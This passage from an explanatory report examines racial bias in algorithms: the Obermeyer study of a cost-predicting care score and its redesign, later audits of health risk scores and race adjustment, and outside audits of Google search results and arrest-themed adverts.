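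The paper's abstract describes the simulated change as a rise in the share of Black patients "receiving additional help", but the figures cover patients the software automatically put on the list. Many of them never joined the programme, since about 3% of patients were above the cut-off and only 1.3% enrolled.

### Other labels, and what doctors changed

Spending was a defensible label because the programme aimed partly to save money. It was also the usual choice. For example, the Society of Actuaries (2016) judged the leading risk models that use insurance claims by how accurately they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A developer could therefore predict avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) instead of total spending,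 or predict illness directly.

The researchers trained one model to predict total costs, one to predict avoidable costs and one to predict the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None of the models used race. The researchers trained them on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
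|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group then accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which could matter to an insurer, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which a care programme might reduce. The model that predicted avoidable costs did better than the total-cost model on every measure except total costs, so even a hospital that cared only about money had a reason to change the label.

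Doctors could correct the score, because they decided whether to enrol many of the patients. To measure the doctors' effect, the researchers compared the people who joined the programme with those whom four simple rules would have chosen for the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
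| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Sickest by prediction among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The second row shows what would have happened if doctors had added no judgement. Actual enrolment was less than one percentage point higher, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test (P = 0.83). They conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but the figures are also consistent with doctors having redressed none of it. The third row shows that doctors could have reached 26.9% with the software's ranking unchanged, if they had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness from each band of scores.

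The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on factors the simulations could not include, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home.

### Reworking the score with its manufacturer

The researchers then took their results to the manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. This total depends on the size of the dataset, so it is mainly useful as a baseline for measuring improvement.

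The two sides then rebuilt the model with a new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the same patients, kinds of input and training process, and still left out race. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The improvement came from changing what the model predicted. In KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals*, a digest of the day's reporting, the medical news site Stat wrongly attributes it to replacing insurance claims with patients' biological data.

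The 84% comes from the company's historical data. The researchers, who worked on the new version unpaid, did not follow patients under it. When they published, they only hoped that the company would include such improvements in a later release.

### The company's reply and the regulators' letter

The paper did not name the software, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes, but reporters soon identified it as Impact Pro, a product of Optum. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest health insurer in the United States.

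UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that Impact Pro also uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company says the score is one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the most important is the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

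The first part of this reply is true, as the study's own figures show, but it does not answer the criticism, because hospitals used the score to find people who needed care, and even an accurate forecast of spending was the wrong tool for that. The second part is stronger as a description of how hospitals should use the product. But at the hospital in the study, the top 3% went onto the list automatically, and the doctors' choices barely changed the racial make-up of the programme.

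Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst whom Fierce Healthcare interviewed, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. Christine Vogeli, who co-wrote the study, also directed evaluation and research at a centre within Partners HealthCare, a Massachusetts health system. She told The Washington Post (2019) that when the team there first tested the software, they mapped the highest scores and found them concentrated in some of Boston's richest suburbs. After that they used it only in a limited way, alongside other information. A careful customer could therefore notice the problem and reduce the harm, but the mismatch between cost and need was already in the product.

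On 25 October 2019, the day after the news broke, two New York officials wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. Linda Lacewell ran the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers, and Howard Zucker was the state's health commissioner. They told the company to investigate at once and to stop using Impact Pro, or any other data analytics program, unless it could show that the program was not racially discriminatory.

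In the letter, the officials called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", without accusing UnitedHealth of meaning to discriminate. According to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019), they also warned that no insurer or health care company may produce, rely on or promote an algorithm "that has a discriminatory effect". They were judging the algorithm by its effects, a kind of test that federal departments have since dropped from their own rules.

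### What happened afterwards

New York does not appear to have published any outcome of its investigation. After the study, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to major insurers, and in February 2024 Obermeyer testified at a hearing that Wyden chaired, transcribed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). Obermeyer said that the company's first response had been very positive and that their joint work had made the score much less biased. But he said it was "not totally clear" whether the company was now selling the new version or still marketing the original for the same purpose.

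In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written evidence for the hearing, Obermeyer (2024) went further and stated that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. Obermeyer supported this mostly by telling senators that none of the companies had publicly disowned scores of this kind or said that they had stopped using them. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not establish which algorithms any particular hospital was using.

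At the hearing, Wyden suggested that algorithms were discriminating against 100 million patients, and then told colleagues that this was Obermeyer's judgement. Obermeyer had replied only that the cost-predicting scores were probably still in use, and had not endorsed the figure. Obermeyer's own estimate was that such scores may influence the care of about 150 million people a year. That total includes many people who would not have qualified for extra care under any score, and some who would have gained from the bias.

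Optum still offered Impact Pro in or after February 2024, since its product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, carries a notice about that month's cyberattack on Change Healthcare. The page advertises the software as a way to find the people "who will benefit most" from health management programmes by "predicting future risk". Obermeyer had asked Congress to forbid vague descriptions of software that predicts cost. If a score predicts spending, the developer should have to say so, and someone else should test the score on new data, including for each protected group. Obermeyer disclosed that he co-founded a company that offers such tests free of charge.

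### How far the result reaches

The detailed evidence comes from one product at one academic hospital and covers insured patients in a particular type of contract. The manufacturer's replication makes it unlikely that the result was peculiar to that hospital. However, the company ran that analysis itself, only on commercially insured people, and the paper reports little from it beyond the totals. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, told The Washington Post that it was "truly inconceivable" that other companies' scores did not have the same problem. This is a reasonable expectation because cost is widely used as a label, but the study did not test any other company's score.

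The study also compared only two racial groups and did not account for people who belong to several groups at once. In his testimony, Obermeyer extended the argument to poor people, rural patients and people with less education, because they too may get less care than they need. The same mechanism should affect them, though the study did not measure it. At the 2024 hearing, Mark Sendak of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation said that almost no empirical studies had looked for disability bias in the algorithms that health systems use.

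The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because it relies on diagnoses and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than reported. The laboratory results make it hard to attribute the gap merely to how doctors recorded diagnoses.

Other researchers have used the synthetic records that the team released. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* re-examines the three labels and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased one. If that holds for other data, a hospital could check a label for bias before it buys or builds a score.

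Correcting a cost label after the fact may be harder. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) treated chronic conditions as the true outcome and measured how often high or low cost misclassified a patient's health. The error rates differed substantially between patients in the care programme and those outside it. A hospital could therefore get the wrong result if it estimated the errors from its enrolled patients, whose health it knows best, and applied the same correction to everyone else.

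## Later health research: replications, race adjustment and the benefit of extra care

Researchers have audited many more health scores since 2019, but most of these scores predict death, hospital readmission or overdose rather than spending. It therefore remains unclear from these audits whether other companies' cost scores have the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The audits provide mixed evidence for the broader suspicion that health scores in general underrate how ill Black patients are.

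### Errors in both directions

Medicare has penalised American hospitals for excessive readmissions since 2012, so many hospitals score patients and offer extra support to those most likely to return. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) examined four such scores and found that none of the studies validating them had compared Black and white patients.

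Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, made that comparison for three common scores, using 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. In both states the scores missed a larger share of white patients who were readmitted within 30 days, and wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients who were not. They also missed richer patients more often and wrongly flagged poorer ones more often. Flagged patients get extra help, so these errors favoured Black and poorer patients.

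The errors varied in size. In Maryland, a score called LACE predicted that 18.6% of Black patients would be readmitted, when 12.8% were, and that 12.9% of white patients would be, when 11.1% were. A modified version of another score, HOSPITAL, came much closer for both groups, predicting 14.1% and 11.6%. But readmission is itself a proxy for need, and a patient who relapses but cannot get back to a hospital is counted the same as one who stayed well.

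Every week, the Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates a Care Assessment Need score for more than 5 million veterans to estimate their risk of hospital admission or death. The calculation does not include race. In *Improving Racial Equity in the Veterans Health Administration Care Assessment Needs*, Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2021) compared the 2016 scores with deaths the following year, counting anyone at or above the 80th percentile as flagged. Of the Black veterans who died, 35.3% had not been flagged, compared with 26.5% of the white veterans who died. The data covered 4,332,315 people, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans*.

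The researchers conclude that the score underestimates Black veterans' risk of death, but the missed deaths alone are not enough to show this. The Black veterans had a median age of 59 and the white veterans 67, and even a perfectly accurate score can miss a larger share of deaths in a younger group. Suppose a score correctly gives everyone over 65 a 10% risk of dying and everyone else a 2% risk, and flags only the over-65s. In a group of 1,000 people with 800 over 65, 80 flagged people and 4 unflagged people die, so the score misses 5% of deaths. If only 500 are over 65, 50 flagged people and 10 unflagged people die, so the score misses 17%.

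The VA data partly fit this explanation. When the researchers matched veterans on illness and age, 2.9% of the Black veterans and 3.0% of the white veterans died, and their scores were equivalent. However, *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes ongoing work suggesting that the score relies too heavily on age, because Black veterans die younger. Comparing the two groups' death rates at the same score, as the 2019 study compared illness, would settle the matter. Whatever the cause, among the veterans who died, a larger share of Black veterans than white veterans had not been singled out for attention.

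An audit of 2016 scores may also be out of date. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, tracked the version of the score that predicts admission or death within 90 days. Among veterans in the top tenth of scores, the share who were admitted or died in that period fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for those from 2020. Part of the fall came during the pandemic, when people used health care differently.

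STORM, another VA score, estimates the risk of overdose, suicide-related events and death among patients who take prescription opioids. The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model* describes a 2023 study of 84,473 veterans whose scores were in the top 10% but not the top 5%. Over the next six months, the VA recorded overdoses and suicide-related events less often among Black veterans than among white veterans with similar scores, the reverse of the 2019 pattern. White veterans more often get care outside the VA, so some of their overdoses are missing from its records and the real difference may be larger. List and colleagues report that the VA's own analysts also found differences in STORM's errors by race, but struggled to interpret the results for small groups such as American Indian veterans or women over 65.

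Overestimating a patient's risk does harm when a high score lowers their priority for care. In a crisis, hospitals may ration intensive care using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), giving lower priority to patients whose scores indicate that they are likely to die. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021), a study of 95,549 intensive care patients, found that Black patients died less often than white patients with the same score. Rationing by the score would therefore have given Black patients too low a priority. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026) cites a study of 166,751 patients in which SOFA and two other severity scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

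Fewer studies look at poverty or at countries outside the United States. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites Dutch research showing that SCORE2, a European risk score for heart disease, works less well for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviews 17 American studies of low-income patients. One of these, on children with asthma, found an error rate 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter as for the rest. Health records were incomplete for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the better-off ones.

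Another study in that review found no such gap. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California predicted which chronically ill adults would report trouble with food, money or housing, and their model performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups. It was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.68, which means that a randomly chosen person with such trouble would get a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it 68% of the time.

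### What the reviews count

In 2020, Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to review the evidence on algorithms and racial disparities. AHRQ's *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (2023) found 17 studies of whether algorithms affect these disparities. The algorithm preserved or widened a disparity in 11 studies, narrowed one in 5, and had no effect in 1.

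The 11 studies include algorithms that left an existing gap unchanged, and researchers tend to study algorithms they already suspect, so these counts do not mean that about two-thirds of health algorithms widen gaps. The 17 studies also concentrate on a few uses, such as rationing care in a crisis, emergency care and cancer screening. AHRQ rated all 17 at moderate or high risk of bias, and none was a randomised trial.

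The review also covered 44 studies of possible remedies, three of which were among the 17, for a total of 58. Only 7 of the 58 used an algorithm to manage patients or reported what happened to real patients. The others estimated what would happen if doctors followed the algorithm, which they may not do in practice. A later review in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reported by the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, covered 63 studies, of which 51 were modelling exercises. It also found that algorithms can narrow gaps, widen them or leave them unchanged.

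### Do the sickest patients gain most?

A trial in Camden, New Jersey, is relevant to the assumption that the neediest patients gain most from a care programme. It tested a well-known form of "hotspotting", which directs intensive help to the people who use hospitals most. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 hospital patients with complex medical and social problems to the programme or to usual care. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited the programme's patients after discharge, coordinated their appointments and connected them with social services.

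Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group were back in hospital. The margin of error ran from about 6 percentage points in the programme's favour to 8 against it, so a modest benefit remains possible. Admissions fell among the programme's patients after they enrolled, but by a similar amount in the control group. People who have just been in hospital repeatedly are often at their worst, and many improve without special help. A figure such as the 27% fall in preventable admissions that Razzano cites for care management programmes is therefore convincing only if it comes from a comparison with similar patients who were not enrolled.

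The Camden trial undermines the idea that very ill, frequent hospital patients will benefit from extra care simply because they need so much. But it tested only one programme, and its main measure was readmission. It does not show that the programme in the 2019 hospital study failed, or that no patient in Camden benefited.

For a patient with features x, the benefit of a programme is the chance of a bad outcome without it minus the chance with it:

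benefit(x) = P(Y = 1 | x, no programme) − P(Y = 1 | x, programme)

A risk score normally estimates only the first term. The invented figures below show how a ranking by that term can go wrong.

| Patient | Chance of admission without the programme | Chance with the programme | Admissions prevented per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced heart failure | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Badly controlled diabetes | 50% | 35% | 15 |
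| Mild asthma | 10% | 9% | 1 |

A hospital that fills 100 places by risk will choose the patients with heart failure and prevent 2 admissions, whereas giving the places to the patients with diabetes would prevent 15. The ranking by risk could be fair in the sense of the 2019 study, with equally ill Black and white patients getting equal scores, and the hospital would still prevent far fewer admissions than it could.

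Equally ill people may also benefit differently from extra care. If a nurse can arrange transport for patients who keep missing appointments, those patients may gain more than others who already see a doctor regularly, and a ranking by illness would not reflect this. Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because it requires data on similar patients with and without the programme, ideally from a trial. A hospital might also decide that its sickest patients have the strongest claim to help even if others would gain more, but it should make that moral choice openly.

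Coots and colleagues apply the same reasoning to diabetes screening. They trained two simple models on about 18,000 people, one with race and one without. The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian people and overestimated it for white people. Yet 94% of people got the same screening recommendation from both models, and adding race increased the total estimated benefit by only 0.2%. Most people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where the benefits of screening barely outweigh its drawbacks. This result depends on a simplified estimate of those benefits and drawbacks, and it applies to tests that anyone can have. When places are scarce, someone can lose a place that would have helped them a great deal because of a small error in the ranking.

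### Race as an input

The longest-running dispute over race in medical algorithms is about the equations that estimate kidney function. The rate at which the kidneys filter blood is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard American equations used to give Black patients a higher estimate than other patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level.

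This adjustment could delay treatment. Suppose it raises the estimate by 16%, and patients start accruing waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualifies. A Black patient with the same blood test gets an estimate of 20.9 and has to wait until the disease is worse. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, object more generally to using race as a stand-in for biology, which they say has led to inappropriate and harmful treatment. They want algorithms to account for social and environmental causes of illness instead.

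In September 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race, and the VA required all its laboratories to use it by April 2022. The body that runs the national transplant system then banned race-based estimates from decisions about who qualifies for a kidney. In December 2022 it told every kidney transplant programme to search its records by 3 January 2024 for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under the new equation. The programmes had to apply to have the lost waiting time added and tell the patients. The added time can matter a great deal because waits are long. Coots and colleagues note that in 2021 the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years, and more than half of the candidates were expected to die or leave the list before getting one.

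The VA's analysis of the change found no difference in the estimated number of veterans with chronic kidney disease, but it found more Black veterans in stages three and four of the disease, which has five stages. Diagnoses rose in regions where more Black veterans live, so the VA may need to move specialists and money there.

Coots and colleagues argue against simply dropping race. They say the adjustment was meant to make estimates accurate for each group, and that without it an equation typically makes Black patients look sicker than they are, which can lead to unnecessary treatment. AHRQ adds that a lower estimate may disqualify a patient from a drug or a clinical trial, or lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose. If policymakers want more Black patients to receive kidneys, Coots and colleagues think they should say so and write that goal into the rules for allocating organs. To estimate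 kidney function, the researchers favour an equation that replaces race with a second blood marker, cystatin C, and is roughly accurate for all groups. Where that test is available, there is much less reason to use race.

Leaving race out of a score can also reduce the number of Black patients who get help. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, examined colorectal cancer risk in 77,836 adults, recruited mainly through community health centres in twelve southeastern states. Family history is normally a strong predictor of this cancer, but it was a much weaker one for the Black participants.

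| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history of the disease | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know their family history | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed the disease within 10 years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds of disease with a reported family history, relative to those without | 0.98 | 1.74 |

A record with no family history is weak evidence of low risk if relatives went undiagnosed or nobody asked about them. A model without race cannot account for this. The researchers' first model, which left race out, estimated a single odds ratio of 1.26 for family history, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. They then added race and let the effect of family history differ between the two groups.

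When the model included race, 74.4% of the people in the top half of predicted risk were Black, compared with 66.1% when it did not. Black people made up 69.1% of the sample and developed the cancer slightly more often, so the model without race had put too few of them in the top half. The result held when Zink and colleagues accounted for education, income and insurance.

Adding race hardly improved the model's ability to rank people by risk, as the AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613. It mostly improved calibration, because the model without race had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. The researchers worked from existing records and did not use either model to invite anyone for screening. They warn that adding race may do harm elsewhere, for example when a model predicts a biased label.

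The kidney and cancer findings are compatible because the two adjustments had different effects. The kidney adjustment made Black patients look healthier, which could delay their care, while the cancer adjustment raised their estimated risk, which could bring them more screening. AHRQ found four algorithms that used race, and three narrowed gaps or could have done so. One was a revised kidney allocation system, whose designers included race to reduce an existing disparity.

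Other cases are harder to judge because nobody has published the necessary comparison. A calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean predicted lower chances of success for Black and Hispanic women until its developers removed race as an input in 2021. Chakradeo and colleagues state that the old version steered non-white women towards caesareans, but Coots and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. Coots and colleagues add that the developers did not report the new version's accuracy for each racial group.

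New American equations for predicting heart disease also leave out race, and use the deprivation of a patient's postcode area instead. Switching to them would make about 17 million adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger proportion of Black adults than of white adults. Many of those people may have had little to gain from the drugs, because the old equations overestimated risk in every group.

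### Fixes on stored records and in live care

Researchers have proposed many ways to repair biased health scores but have tested most of them only on past records. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies published up to November 2022. The remedies included adding or removing race, choosing another label, rebalancing the training data and correcting the finished scores. Researchers reported success in 30 of the studies, but each team used its own standard for success, and none had tested its remedy in live care.

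Gadhoumi and colleagues' tally is also rough. They list the 2019 hospital study as one of two with no observable effect, although the study's new label cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84% in the manufacturer's data.

Parikh and colleagues gave Black veterans more weight when retraining the VA's Care Assessment Need score, but the share of deaths missed fell only from 35.3% to 34.1% for Black veterans and from 26.5% to 25.4% for white veterans. Fitting separate models by race did not close the gap either. If the gap comes mainly from age, as in the example of the over-65s, retraining can do little to reduce it.

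A study of Medicare, also using stored data, had a better result. Medicare uses a formula that predicts spending to adjust its payments to insurers for how ill their members are. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested revised formulas on data from 4.4 million people. They reached fairer spending targets for racial and ethnic minorities without worsening the formula's overall fit. This does not show whether insurers would spend the extra money on those patients.

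Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, developed AEquity, a method for detecting a distorted label before anyone builds a full model. It uses an autoencoder, a small network that compresses and then reconstructs each patient's record. The researchers train the network on increasingly large samples from one group and track how the reconstruction error falls. From that curve they estimate how many records the network needs, a measure of how hard the group's records are to learn. They do this for each group and each possible label. If a label picks out similar Black and white patients as high risk, the estimates for the two groups should be close.

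They tried this on a small sample of the hospital cost data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. When the label was total cost, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

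It was an easy test, because the 2019 study had already shown which label caused the bias. AEquity also compares only what is in the records. If doctors had failed to diagnose illnesses in many Black patients, the high-risk groups could look alike in the records even though the Black patients were sicker. A hospital that used AEquity would still need an independent measure of health, such as blood tests.

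The race-free kidney equation is much further into clinical use than any of these methods. Laboratories use it for real patients, and transplant programmes have had to correct waiting times because of it. Race-neutral lung function tests may follow. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a race-neutral equation for interpreting lung function, and the VA began comparing the old and new equations on its own data and asking veterans for their views. Some VA medical centres have already switched, but they still collect the race-specific results to see whom the change affects. A diagnosis of worse lung function may bring a patient treatment or disability benefits, but it may also rule out surgery or a job as a firefighter.

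## Outside audits of search results

Google does not publish its ranking code or its records of who clicked on what, so researchers have to audit its search engine from outside. Noble did this by hand for several years, and others have since done it with hundreds or thousands of queries.

### The searches for "black girls"

Noble first tried the phrase in 2009, when a friend, André Brock, suggested it, and she thought the result was an aberration. The search made while her stepdaughter and nieces were visiting came later, and her book dates it to autumn 2010 in the introduction but to spring 2011 in the first chapter. That chapter, *A Society, Searching* (Noble, 2018), covers 2009 to 2015 and reproduces the searches as dated screenshots.

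The main screenshot shows the first page of results for "black girls" on 18 September 2011. By Noble's count, five of the first ten results sexualised Black girls or led to pornography, although she had not typed "porn" or "sex". Three were blogs about the social or cultural lives of Black women and girls, and one belonged to Black Girls, a British rock band of white men. All the adverts beside the results were sexual.

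The later screenshots include Google image searches for "black girls", from April 2014, and for "beautiful" and "ugly". Noble also recorded Google's autocomplete suggestions. For "why are black women so", these ranged from "angry" and "loud" to "attractive" and "confident". Rachelle Linner, who reviewed the book for Technology and Society, notes that searches for Asian, Latino and Hispanic girls returned pornography as well.

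In 2012, Noble wrote about Google's results in Bitch magazine. By August of that year, pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", although it still did for Latina and Asian girls. Noble could not find out what had prompted the change. At the end of 2012, a site called Black Girls Are Easy ranked first. The Markup (2020), a newsroom that investigates technology companies, reports that Google fixed the problem quickly but made no official statement. By 2020 the search returned non-profit groups such as Black Girls Code, which teaches girls to program.

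### Why Noble blames advertising

In 2013 an advertising agency made posters for the United Nations that placed real Google suggestions over women's mouths. One set of suggestions completed "women cannot" with "drive", "be bishops" and "be trusted". The posters presented search suggestions as a reflection of what users believe. Noble thinks this blames the public and ignores the company that decides what appears first.

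Noble attributes the results partly to Google's reliance on advertising, arguing that the company "biases search to its own economic interests" and those of its advertisers. Noble also points to the size of groups, and told Colorlines, a news site about race, that men looking for pornography largely determine what a search for girls and women brings up. Black girls would be outnumbered even if they all searched for themselves.

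The ranking makes matters worse because people assume the top result is the most popular, the most credible or both. In 2012, 83% of Americans who used search engines used Google, and most people surveyed could not tell paid adverts from ordinary results. Noble's most serious example is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine worshippers at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. Roof had searched for "black on white crime" and found a white nationalist group's website rather than FBI crime figures. According to a review in the journal Leonardo, Roof said that his "racial awareness" had been "cultivated online". This is his own account, and nobody can know what he would have done if other pages had come first.

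Part of this argument holds whatever Google's motives were. Someone who types "black girls" has not asked for pornography, so its popularity is a poor reason for showing it. But the screenshots cannot show whether commercial interests produced the results. The same page could have appeared because Google favoured its advertisers, because pornographers were good at getting their sites ranked, or because many searchers clicked on those sites.

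### What the critics dispute

Most reviewers welcomed Noble's book. Christian (2019) judged that it demolishes the idea that technology is neutral, while Linner objected mainly to its politicised language. The geographer Ryan Burns made the most detailed criticism of its method, though he agrees with Noble that search should become a public resource.

Burns (2019) points out that readers see only screenshots of what an algorithm produced, not the algorithm itself. Google often tests several versions of its algorithm at once, so a screenshot cannot show which part of the system caused a result. Burns adds that Noble at first separates ordinary results, paid adverts and manipulation by website owners, but later calls all of them "the algorithm".

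Burns also asks how much of each page came from Google's data about the person searching, such as their location and past searches. Noble partly anticipated this question. She had expected her laptop's long history of Black feminist reading to change the results for "black girls", but it did not. In 2015 she searched for "professor style" while logged in to her account and got pictures of people who did not look like her. These checks make it unlikely that her habits produced the results, but they cannot show how much the results varied among other users.

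Burns's last objection is that the web was already full of racist material, which a search engine may merely show. LaToya Shambo, who runs the digital marketing firm Black Girl Digital, made a similar point to The Markup, saying that pornographers had probably done more than people writing for young Black women to create pages Google could associate with "Black girls". Noble replied that there were many Black communities online and that search engines did not seem to pick them up. Settling this would require a list of all the pages Google could have shown, which only Google has.

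Noble's sample is also small and selective. She describes it as "only a handful of illustrative searches". She chose many of the queries because she already suspected what they would return, and usually printed one screenshot of each. Her evidence therefore can't establish how often searches about Black women go wrong, or whether they go wrong more often than searches about other people.

Noble describes her work as a close look at a snapshot of the web, read against the history of race and gender in the United States. She did not set out to estimate how often biased results appear. White Americans used the image of the sexually insatiable Black woman to excuse rape under slavery. Noble also argues that a critic can object to a racist television programme without knowing how to build a cathode ray tube. This is a fair defence of her central finding, because one dated page is enough to show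 that Google answered an innocent query with pornography, and the history explains why that was more than a nuisance. The defence works less well for her larger claim that such results are fundamental to how the web operates, not occasional glitches, because that claim is about how common they are.

Urman and Makhortykh systematically audited Google's text results for queries about men and women of different nationalities. Both the ordinary and the sponsored results sexualised women, particularly women from the Global South and East. The pattern Noble found therefore extends beyond one phrase and beyond the United States. Because it also appears in the ordinary results, paid placement alone cannot explain it.

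### Adverts that suggest an arrest

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, studied adverts after a search for her name brought up one that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" It came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. The company had no arrest record for her. It did have arrest records for women called Jill Foley and Jill Schneider, but its adverts for their names did not mention arrest.

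Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether this was a pattern using 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names that parents give mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. For each first name, Sweeney collected the full names of real people from the web, 2,184 in all. Where there was a photograph, 88% of the people with Black-associated names appeared to be Black, and 96% of those with white-associated names appeared to be white.

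In September and October 2012, Sweeney searched for every full name on google.com and on the news site reuters.com, where Google also supplied the adverts. Sweeney used different computers and browsers in different parts of the country, and cleared the browser's history before each search. Of the four companies that advertised most, only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest".

| | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
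|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate adverts on Reuters | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, adverts with the word "arrest" | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Instant Checkmate adverts on Google | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, adverts suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

Sweeney's best-known figure is that a Black-associated name was 25% more likely to get an advert suggesting an arrest. It comes from the Reuters percentages, which were 60% for Black-associated names and 48% for white-associated names. These percentages cover only names that drew an Instant Checkmate advert, so they leave out how often the company's adverts appeared, which was the larger difference on Google. Searches there produced about 40 adverts suggesting an arrest for every 100 Black-associated names, and about 4 for every 100 white-associated names.

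The choice of names explains little of this gap. Sweeney deliberately collected extra people for some white-associated first names, including Katelyn and Molly, that drew no Instant Checkmate adverts on Google. Excluding the five largest of these name groups raises the white figure only to about 5 per 100. Some individual names did not fit the pattern. On Reuters, 81% of searches for people called Dustin, a white-associated name, brought up an "arrest" advert, while most adverts for people called Imani, a Black-associated name, were neutral.

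Sweeney could not determine who was responsible for the disparity. Instant Checkmate said that it had given Google the same wording for groups of last names and had not chosen wording by first name. In a statement quoted by The Markup, Google said that it does no racial profiling and that advertisers choose their own keywords. These statements could both be true, because an advertiser can supply several wordings for one search, and Google's system gradually favours whichever gets more clicks. If searchers clicked on ads containing "arrest" more often beside Black-associated names, their clicks could have led the system to produce the disparity.

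Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) found another possible cause by buying adverts themselves, which gave them figures that Google shares only with advertisers. For *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, they targeted 865 combinations of first and last names. After six weeks, Google had shown significantly more of their adverts beside Black names than beside white ones, although people were almost equally likely to click on the adverts in either case.

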